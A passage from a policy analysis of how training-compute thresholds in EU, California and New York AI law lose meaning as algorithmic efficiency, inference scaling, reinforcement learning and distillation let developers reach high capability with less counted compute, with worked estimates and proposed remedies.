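Deliberate misreporting is a separate problem. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, without setting up an independent technical way to check them. Heim and Koessler suggest that cloud companies could verify compute, but this is still mostly a proposal. The naval treaties also lacked independent checks, though the European Commission, unlike the naval powers, can investigate and fine developers.

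### How fast a fixed number loses meaning

Algorithmic efficiency has improved much faster than the equipment on fishing boats. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. In early 2025, Amodei put the fall in cost at fourfold a year, which corresponds to halving every six months.

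If the compute needed halves every *h* months, a capability that once took 10^25 operations takes 10^25 ÷ 2^(*m*/*h*) after *m* months.

| Halving time | Yearly improvement | Operations needed after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 5.5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
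| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.9 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^22 |

The EU threshold dates from 2023, so the last column roughly describes the situation at the end of 2026. At the central estimate, a developer could now match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations using less than a twentieth of the compute. At the fastest rate, it would need less than 10^23 operations, the level below which the Commission doesn't normally treat a model as general-purpose.

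These figures probably overstate the change for small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement came from methods that help more as training gets larger, and that progress for small models had been far slower than earlier work assumed. Someone training with 4 × 10^23 operations may therefore benefit less than the table implies. But the table also leaves out gains from using more compute when running a model, and none of these laws counts that compute.

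In Europe, most of the pressure has been to raise the thresholds, whereas fishing limits must come down to hold fishing power constant. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. According to Ansari's paper on hardware, Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 with regular reviews.

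Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what it is meant to catch. If it is meant to catch any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, it should fall as training methods improve, because the danger doesn't shrink when other models get better. But the EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which favors raising the threshold as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler estimate that the largest runs grow about fourfold a year. At that rate they grow 64-fold in three years, and a fixed threshold that once caught only the most advanced models also catches many less advanced ones. New York defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage rather than by rank among models, so the argument for a lower threshold is stronger there.

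Legislators have considered a threshold that adjusts automatically. An early draft of SB 1047, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations "in 2024". This would have kept the capability standard fixed as methods improved, but developers would have had to predict benchmark results before training. The final bill used a plain number. The EU instead lets the Commission change its threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to doing so as of April 2026, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

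### Whether developers have stayed below the thresholds on purpose

Pistillo and Villalobos describe loopholes that developers could use, but no developer is publicly known to have sized a training run to stay under one of these thresholds. There also seems to be no published test of whether AI models bunch at the thresholds, like the one Ito and Sallee did for Japanese cars.

This is weak evidence that nobody has responded. The EU could not fine developers until August 2026, California's law is less than a year old, and New York's hasn't taken effect. Developers also keep many compute figures secret, so outsiders have to estimate them.

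Even with good figures, a test would have little statistical power. Suppose 60 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^26. On average, three or four would fall between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 by chance, and that is the narrowest range the EU's 30 percent margin of error allows. A researcher would need to find at least eight there, a result with about a 2 percent probability of occurring by chance.

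The notifications that developers send to the Commission would help only partly. They give training compute to two significant figures, but developers don't have to submit them for models below the threshold, so they would not show a cluster of models just under 10^25. Researchers with access to the notifications could look for the other sign of a notch, an unusually empty range just above the threshold.

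## Inference scaling and reinforcement learning as substitutes for pretraining, 2024 to 2026

No law with a training-compute threshold counts the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. This omission mattered little while models answered almost immediately. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its scores on hard mathematics problems kept rising as it used more compute on each problem, an effect researchers call *inference scaling*. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning. The laws do count compute used for reinforcement learning, but at first it improved models far more per operation than pretraining did. Both methods can let a developer reach a given capability with less pretraining.

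### How a model learns to reason

Developers make a reasoning model by giving a pretrained model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and training makes it more likely to produce the steps found in the successful ones. Over many rounds, the model learns habits such as breaking a problem into parts and going back when an approach fails, and its attempts usually get longer.

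A model uses about two operations per parameter to write each token, so one with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^15 to write 10,000. A user can also run the model many times on one problem and keep the best attempt, which works well when attempts are easy to check.

Most of the early gains came from longer reasoning. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, published in November 2025 by Oxford researcher Toby Ord, compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. When both models wrote the same number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7 was only a little better. But reinforcement learning had also taught it to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which improved its performance much more.

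### Ord's argument about thresholds

Ord had already considered what this could mean for regulation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Earlier research suggested that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

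Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and someone runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference. That adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude to its effective training compute, so the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. It would match models above every threshold now in law without triggering any of them. Ord wrote in February 2025 that inference scaling threatened to "break this entire approach". In the revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), published that October, he said only that it complicates the use of thresholds.

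Adding orders of magnitude is the same as multiplying powers, so Ord's rule has the same form as the formula for a product whose performance is x^0.6 × y^0.4. With this form, enough of the uncounted input can always make up for a cut in the counted one.

Ord doesn't think the rule holds without limit. Many ways of using more inference reach a plateau that extra compute can't exceed, and raising the plateau takes substantial research. A model of GPT-4's level with 100,000 times the inference might have no good use for most of it. But he also argued that developers were raising the plateaus quickly, and pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. However, these are different models, so the comparison shows only that o3 could use a very large budget, not that a small model could have used the same budget to catch up with it.

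Extra inference also costs money every time someone uses the model. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. Ord therefore expects the first threat to come from people who use a huge amount of inference on a few important tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons.

### Estimates from before reasoning models

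One of the estimates behind Ord's rule came from *Trading off compute in training and inference*, which Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson wrote for the research institute Epoch AI in July 2023. They studied five techniques, including repeated attempts, step-by-step reasoning and a search method that game-playing programs use. The amount of training compute a developer could save depended heavily on the task.

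| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute per answer | Cut in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that need reasoning in steps or divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking, such as code with automatic tests | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The first row excludes tasks that depend on specific facts or very concrete skills, because a model that never learned a fact usually can't recover it by thinking for longer.

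Villalobos and Atkinson also found limits to the trade-off. In the board game Hex, it disappeared as programs approached perfect play. Combining two techniques usually saved less than the sum of their separate savings, because both often worked in the same way. They expected few economically important tasks to belong in the last row, though programming has since become one of the main things AI companies compete over.

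They also expected companies to keep inference cheap in widely used models, and to reserve more powerful versions that use more inference compute for themselves or a few customers.

### Ruiloba Portilla's measurements

Three years later, there were enough reasoning models to look for the trade-off in test results. Ruiloba Portilla did this in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), during a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ceiling on training compute. The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs standard tests on models, and most of the training-compute figures were Epoch AI's estimates.

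The main analysis used four tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results into eight bands by tokens used and into narrow bands by training compute, then averaged the ten best scores in each combination of bands.

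Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of inference tokens. Within each band of training compute, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. On a chart of training compute against tokens, the combinations that gave the same score formed a rough L. Near the corner of the L, a developer can replace some training with inference. Further along one arm, even a huge number of extra tokens makes up for very little training, and along the other, extra training saves few tokens. The curve has the same shape when a product's performance is the harmonic mean of two inputs. More of one input can make up for a small cut in the other, but no finite amount can make up for a large one.

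To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, or 1.16 orders. Both figures fall within the one to two orders that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated, so the general conclusion stands. On the quoted counts, though, substituting inference for pretraining takes somewhat fewer extra tokens than a factor of 25 would require.

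Replacing training compute with inference compute may take less inference compute than these figures suggest, because they count tokens rather than operations. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of training compute usually scale parameters and training text equally. A tenfold cut in training compute then makes the model about 3.2 times smaller (the square root of 10), so each token takes about 3.2 times fewer operations. Generating 14.4 times as many tokens would therefore need only about 4.6 times as much inference compute, and generating 25 times as many would need about 7.9 times as much.

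Ruiloba Portilla also grouped the models by the half-year of their release. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, but returns diminished in every period. Scores generally peaked at higher token counts in later periods, which supports Ord's point that developers are raising the plateaus. The gain from each proportional increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

### Two models from the same developer

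Comparing two OpenAI models avoids some of the problems of comparing models from different developers. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. Both use only part of their parameters for each token, 3.6 billion in the smaller model and 5.1 billion in the larger, so the larger model needs only about 1.4 times as much compute per token. Comparing their token counts is therefore close to comparing their inference compute.

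The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score rose 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's for the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, but the larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder tests. These results suggest that inference replaces training least effectively on harder tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla writes at one point that the opposite is true. A developer who cut training compute would therefore have most trouble recovering performance on difficult problems, which concern regulators most. The evidence is thin because each rate of improvement comes from only two settings, low and high effort.

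Very small models may gain nothing from longer reasoning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared models trained on examples of reasoning with models trained to answer directly. On open-ended tasks, reasoning was worth its compute for models with about 7 billion parameters or more. Smaller models often explored dead ends or restated the problem, and much of their output therefore consisted of long wrong answers.

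### Limits of the benchmark data

Except in the gpt-oss comparison, the curves connect different models rather than following one model as its budget grows. Newer models tend to write more and be better trained, so some of the apparent benefit of extra tokens may come from better training. The same problem affects the trade-off figure of 14.4 times. If the models near 10^24 operations that reached 70 percent were newer than those near 10^25, better methods made up for part of their smaller training runs, and making up for all of it with tokens alone would require an increase of more than 14.4 times.

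The plateaus are also partly a product of the tests. A score can't go above 100 percent, so the curves have to flatten near the top even if the models are still getting better at harder problems.

Ruiloba Portilla also acknowledges that few models fall into each combination of bands, that many training-compute figures are rough estimates, and that most of the questions are about science or mathematics and have answers that are easy to verify. The data also leave out running a model many times and keeping the best attempt. Villalobos and Atkinson found their largest trade-offs with that method, so a determined user might get more from a small model than the measured plateaus suggest.

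### What a tenfold cut in training compute costs

Suppose a developer can train either a model with 300 billion parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens (about 10^25 operations) or one with 95 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens (about 10^24). The larger model answers a hard question in 1,000 tokens, using 2 × 300 billion × 1,000 = 6 × 10^14 operations. The smaller one needs 14,400 tokens for an equally good answer, or 2.7 × 10^15 operations. The table shows the total compute for training each model and generating its answers, and includes the higher estimate, in which the smaller model needs 25 times as many tokens as the larger one.

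| Questions answered | Larger model | Smaller model, 14.4 times the tokens | Smaller model, 25 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 1 billion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 billion | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^25 |
| 100 billion | 7.0 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^26 |

The smaller model uses less compute in total until it has answered about 2 to 4 billion questions. A service that answered a billion questions a day would lose that saving within a week. A company with a mass market would therefore pay a lot to stay under a threshold this way.

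For someone with only 1,000 questions, the extra inference comes to about 2 × 10^18 operations, or an hour and a half on an Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed. At $2 an hour that costs $3, or about $30 at a tenth of that efficiency. Training the larger model instead of the smaller one would take another 6.4 million chip-hours, or about $13 million. If the smaller model's weights are public, the user doesn't have to pay for its training either. So using extra inference to get around a training threshold is cheapest when a person needs a few very good answers, as in Ord's weapons example.

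The cost of a given capability also falls over time, though estimates of the rate vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at roughly 5 to 10 times a year and warns that small models do disproportionately well on benchmarks. In one of its examples, a model in April 2025 needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems, and a newer model in December needed 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

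### Reinforcement learning in the training total

The EU guidelines and New York's law count reinforcement learning compute, but they give each operation the same weight as one in pretraining. In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argued that simply adding up the operations can therefore underestimate a model's capabilities. It estimated that o1 needed less than 10 percent more training compute than the model OpenAI probably built it from, and said that using that additional compute for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing.

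DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better documented case. The company trained its V3 model further with reinforcement learning, using about a fifth as much compute as the original pretraining. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 10 percent to 71 percent. The extra training brought the total to about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold.

Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* uses the related model R1 to argue that extra inference lets a model below the threshold match the best models above it. According to the paper, R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train and matched o1's reported performance. But o1 also reasons at length before it answers, so longer reasoning can't by itself explain how R1 matched o1 with less training. R1-Zero's improvement over V3 is stronger evidence, because both started from the same pretrained model.

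A developer near a threshold could gain a lot from this undercounting. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training lets a developer cut pretraining about tenfold for the same performance. A company that pretrained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and added 9 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning would have a legal total of 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold, but the model could perform like a non-reasoning model pretrained with 9 × 10^25. The tenfold figure is rough, varies between tests, and includes the benefit of longer answers.

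Ord expects reinforcement learning to become a much less efficient use of compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match 100 times as much inference.

The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total compute because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning takes 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds about 9 percent to the total. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached equal amounts in July 2025. If Ord is right, a plain sum will undercount reinforcement learning less in future, because each further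 gain will require a large amount of compute that the law counts.

Epoch AI replied that the evidence for Ord's figure is thin. It comes from a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on the compute axis, and training methods have probably improved since. In one study, a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The same improvement on o1's charts would make reinforcement learning about as effective as inference. But the study used far less compute, so its result may not hold for the largest models.

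### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before 2025, OpenAI trained each numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch AI's list of large models includes an imprecise estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for either model.

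Epoch AI's explanation is commercial, though the timing could suggest a response to regulation, since the EU's duties for the most powerful models also took effect in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, new methods had made reinforcement learning a better use of compute than more pretraining. In its illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same overall performance with $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but the experiments would have taken more time and compute than it could spare while competitors were catching up.

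Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster".

This is an outside interpretation, but it fits the evidence better than avoidance does. OpenAI was already using reasoning training in September 2024, almost a year before the EU duties began. Its smaller final training run did not mean that it was using less compute overall. According to Epoch AI, its spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because companies would return to larger runs once they knew how to scale the new methods.

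Other developers continued to cross the thresholds. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Companies with many customers also have a commercial reason to use more training compute than they need. They can train a small model on far more text than would be efficient if only training compute mattered, because a small model is cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla found that models' parameter counts, relative to the most efficient size for their training compute, had fallen by about 42 percent a year. A developer avoiding a training compute threshold would instead use less compute for training and more for inference.

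Commercial motives explain the shift to reasoning models well, and there is no good evidence that regulation caused it. Whatever the cause, the shift weakens a fixed threshold on training compute to much the same degree, just as satellite navigation weakened limits on fishing days regardless of why skippers bought it.

### Changing what the threshold counts

Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold for reasoning models. The law could cover any model pretrained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model above perhaps 10^24 that was post-trained to use a lot of inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. As reasoning training becomes standard, the lower threshold would also become the effective one for most language models, including those from smaller companies that the higher threshold was meant to exempt. A developer could avoid the lower threshold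 by releasing a pretrained model without reasoning training and leaving that step to its customers, who could manage it if it took only a fifth as much compute as the original run.

Regulators could instead give reinforcement learning more weight in the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind jointly call for research on better compute measures, but say that nobody yet knows how much each use of compute contributes or how the different uses interact. R1-Zero's gains, for example, depended on starting from a strong pretrained model. If Ord is right about diminishing returns, a fixed weight would soon be wrong. Developers would also have a reason to move compute into the stage with the lowest weight.

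Adding inference to the total would be harder still. The developer doesn't know during training how much compute users will spend on each answer, and the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord's objection is that this would shift regulation from dangerous objects, which current thresholds cover, to dangerous uses of them.

### Tests and duties at the inference stage

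Another approach keeps the threshold unchanged but changes how developers test their models. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess risks. Caparelli Piochi would also have companies declare the largest reasoning budget they offer per request, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses.

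Each of these has a weakness. An AI agent can make hundreds of requests in one task, so a limit per request does little to limit the total. Users of a model with public weights can set any inference budget. Logs help only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which researchers can't yet guarantee. Testing at high budgets is expensive, since tests that cost $10,000 at the normal budget cost $1 million with 100 times as much inference.

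Better tests also don't help if training compute decides which models regulators examine, because the 10^24 model in Ord's argument still escapes. The European Commission can designate such a model because of its capabilities, but Ord notes that California's law doesn't allow this. Epoch AI and its co-writers also suggest regulating whole companies instead of models, which would cover everything a large developer makes but could miss a small developer with one capable model.

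The remaining option is to put duties on the companies that run models for others. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. They work best when the company running the model cooperates. None was adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself, and people who run public models on their own hardware are largely out of reach. Cloud companies can identify a customer who orders thousands of chips for months, but inference arrives as a huge number of small, often automated requests, and inspecting them intrudes on users' privacy. The person with 1,000 hard questions in the example above needed only an hour and a half of extra chip time. A provider could not detect that by volume and would have to look at what the person was asking.

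## Distillation, model reuse and synthetic data, 2024 to 2026

A developer can also shorten its own training run through distillation, in which it trains a *student* model to imitate the answers or predictions of a stronger *teacher* model. The student gains abilities that took compute to develop in the teacher, but a compute threshold usually counts only the compute used to train the student. Someone still has to train the teacher first, and people disagree about how capable a student can become by imitating it.

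### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, a model might see the words "She poured the milk into the" followed by "bowl". Training raises the probability the model gives to "bowl" and lowers the probability of every other word. The model needs many similar sentences to learn that "glass" was just as likely.

A teacher can supply that information at once. For the same words it might give "glass" 40 percent, "bowl" 30, "cup" 20, and everything else the remaining 10. The developer then adjusts the student to reduce

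loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

where the sum covers every possible next token. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

This method needs the teacher's full list of probabilities, which AI companies rarely give to outsiders. An outsider can instead collect the teacher's written answers, throw away the bad ones and use the rest as ordinary training text. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a November 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated these answers with a cheaper model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. According to a former Alibaba engineer, the approach is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse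 it indefinitely.

### Counting the teacher

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^26, operations. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens then takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The teacher must also make a prediction for the student to match on each of those 10 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter, which adds 2 × 500 billion × 10 trillion, or 10^25, operations.

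| What the regulator counts | Operations | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The same, plus the teacher's predictions | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The same, plus the teacher's training | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The middle row depends on the distillation method. If the teacher writes 10 billion tokens of answers instead of making 10 trillion predictions, it uses only 10^22 operations and the total hardly changes. The last row may be unfair to a company that trains ten students from one teacher, because adding the teacher's full training compute to each student's total counts the same operations ten times. Adding a tenth of it to each student brings each total to 2.3 × 10^25, but nobody can work out such shares for a public model with an unknown number of students. The EU guidelines leave out the teacher's training, and New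 York's amended law doesn't mention distillation.

Epoch AI notes that Meta trained the small and mid-sized versions of Llama 4 with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth, which it had not released when the others came out in April 2025. By Meta's figures, the mid-sized Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.2 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters for each token and trained on at least 30 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold. Meta probably wasn't trying to avoid the threshold, since the EU's duties had not begun and small models are cheaper to run.

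A developer that did want to avoid the duties could use the same arrangement. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold but never puts on the market, selling only the student. Ord makes a similar point about the EU law, under which oversight starts only when a developer deploys the model. New York's law partly covers this case, because it requires large developers to report on risks from internal use.

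Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. The law could apply to every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or it could set a threshold ten times lower for models that developers build by reusing other models. The first would cover even a phone-sized model trained on a few thousand answers from a large one. The second would cover the student in the example, whose 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would slightly exceed a lowered EU threshold, but it assumes that distillation saves a factor of ten in compute.

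### How much compute reuse saves

The evidence for the factor of ten is weak. Pistillo and Villalobos infer it mainly from the fact that students can be up to ten times smaller than their teachers, which should mean that training them takes up to ten times less compute. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, Google's language model BERT. But a student that takes less compute than its teacher saves nothing if it is correspondingly worse, so it should be compared with an equally good model trained without a teacher. The paper's evidence for that comparison is a set of experiments in which the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5.

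Two related methods come from reinforcement learning. In *kickstarting*, a student first imitates a trained agent and can then surpass it. In one experiment, the student matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. *Reincarnation* covers other ways of starting from earlier agents. It reduced training by a factor of 10 to 15 when researchers wanted to match the old agent, but only 2 to 5 when they wanted to beat it. These experiments used agents for games and control tasks, so the figures may not carry over to language models. The smaller saving matters most at the frontier, where there is no better model to copy.

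*Model expansion* adds new parameters to a trained model and trains the larger result, which learns faster than a model trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this reduces training compute by 20 to 76 percent, or a factor of about 1.25 to 4. The 76 percent figure comes from an image-recognition model. In the same experiments, the reductions for language models were 39 and 60 percent. Another method saved 45 percent on a version of BERT but 22.5 percent on a version of GPT-2. Most of these models are thousands of times smaller than current ones.

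They recommend that regulators count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 percent of the original training compute. In the scaling law they use, a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Errors vary by about 1 percent from run to run, so an improvement is clear only when error falls by about 2 percent. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4 percent more, which they round up to 15.

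That rule now works poorly because it is based on how well a model predicts text, and fine-tuning can transform what a model does without changing its predictions much. The rule would have excluded o1's reasoning training, for example. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves chart three families of models that improved with less than 10 percent extra compute, and they warn that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure savings.

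*Distillation Scaling Laws*, a large experimental study from 2025, found that distillation beats ordinary training when the teacher already exists or will serve many students, and then only up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. When the developer must train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is generally better. Training a secret teacher just to get one model under a threshold would therefore usually waste compute, whereas a developer that learns from somebody else's teacher avoids the compute needed to train one.

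### Synthetic data and reward models

Developers also use models to write training text, grade existing text and build practice tasks. According to Epoch AI, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. That is an extreme case, but counting an extra quarter could put a model just below the EU threshold over it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used models to create training environments for its Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and marking schemes.

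Epoch AI raises the same concern about reward models for reinforcement learning, but leaving them out of the count probably hides few operations. OpenAI researchers credited a strong "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI calls training such a model computationally intensive because a lab might generate millions of answers to do it. Ten million answers of 10,000 tokens each, written by a model with 100 billion parameters, would take 2 × 10^22 operations, or 0.2 percent of the EU threshold.

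### How close students come to their teachers

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 gives the clearest published comparison. The company trained Alibaba's existing Qwen models on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 had worked through. In the table, training compute is a rough estimate from parameters and tokens, and scores are percentages.

| Model | Training compute | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
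|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 4 × 10^24 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10^24 | 94.3 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 7 billion | 9 × 10^23 | 92.8 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 2 × 10^23 | 83.9 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter student almost matched R1 on MATH-500, the easiest test, but scored little more than half as high as R1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Someone who looked only at MATH-500 would conclude that distillation had copied the teacher with less than a quarter of the compute.

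The 32-billion-parameter student came close on everything, but Alibaba had already used nearly as much compute to pretrain it as DeepSeek used on R1. Distillation replaced only the reasoning training, and it took very little compute. Even if each example was 10,000 tokens long and DeepSeek used it three times, the extra training took about 5 × 10^21 operations, little more than a thousandth of the original run. When DeepSeek gave the same base model a long course of reinforcement learning without a teacher, the model scored only 47.0 on AIME.

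Alibaba found a similar advantage within its own family of models. In its Qwen3 report of May 2025, finishing an 8-billion-parameter model by having it learn from a larger Qwen3 model took 1,800 chip-hours and brought its AIME 2024 score to 74.4, compared with 17,920 chip-hours and a score of 67.6 for reinforcement learning. This supports a tenfold reduction in compute, though only for the last stage of training.

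The comparison is harder to make for the strongest models of 2026 because developers don't disclose their teacher models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which US agencies say it learned from. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that K3 appeared level with American models on the headline benchmarks but argues that a closer look shows it was slightly behind. On Epoch AI's combined capability index, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

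### Training on a model's own best answers

A model can also be the teacher for its own successor. Ord's second argument about inference is that a model can produce better answers when it runs for longer on each question, and a developer can train a new model of the same size on those answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check which answers are correct. For essays, a model could write many drafts, edit them over several rounds and keep the best. The new model then produces some of those answers immediately, and the developer can repeat the process with the new model as the teacher.

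Google DeepMind used distillation in 2017 to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program started with random play and searched through possible moves, which let it play better than its model could alone. After every 25,000 games, training adjusted the model towards the results of the search, which made the next search stronger. Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days, with a rating of 5,185 against the low 3,000s for the best human players. Distillation had brought the final model to about the level of a professional without search, with a rating of 3,055, but search still added more than 2,000 points.

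Unlike a game of Go, most tasks people give language models have no unambiguous outcome. Ord warns that, for language models, the method might stop improving early, need ever larger models, take too long for each round, or work only in subjects such as mathematics.

If it works, the compute counted for a model depends on whether the developer keeps training the same model or trains a new one each round. Suppose each round uses 10^24 operations to generate private data and 3 × 10^24 to train on them. A developer that keeps training the same model passes the EU threshold in the third round, when the model's total reaches 1.2 × 10^25. If it instead trains a new model each round on the latest data, the count for each model stays at 4 × 10^24, because earlier models only generate data and their own training is not counted.

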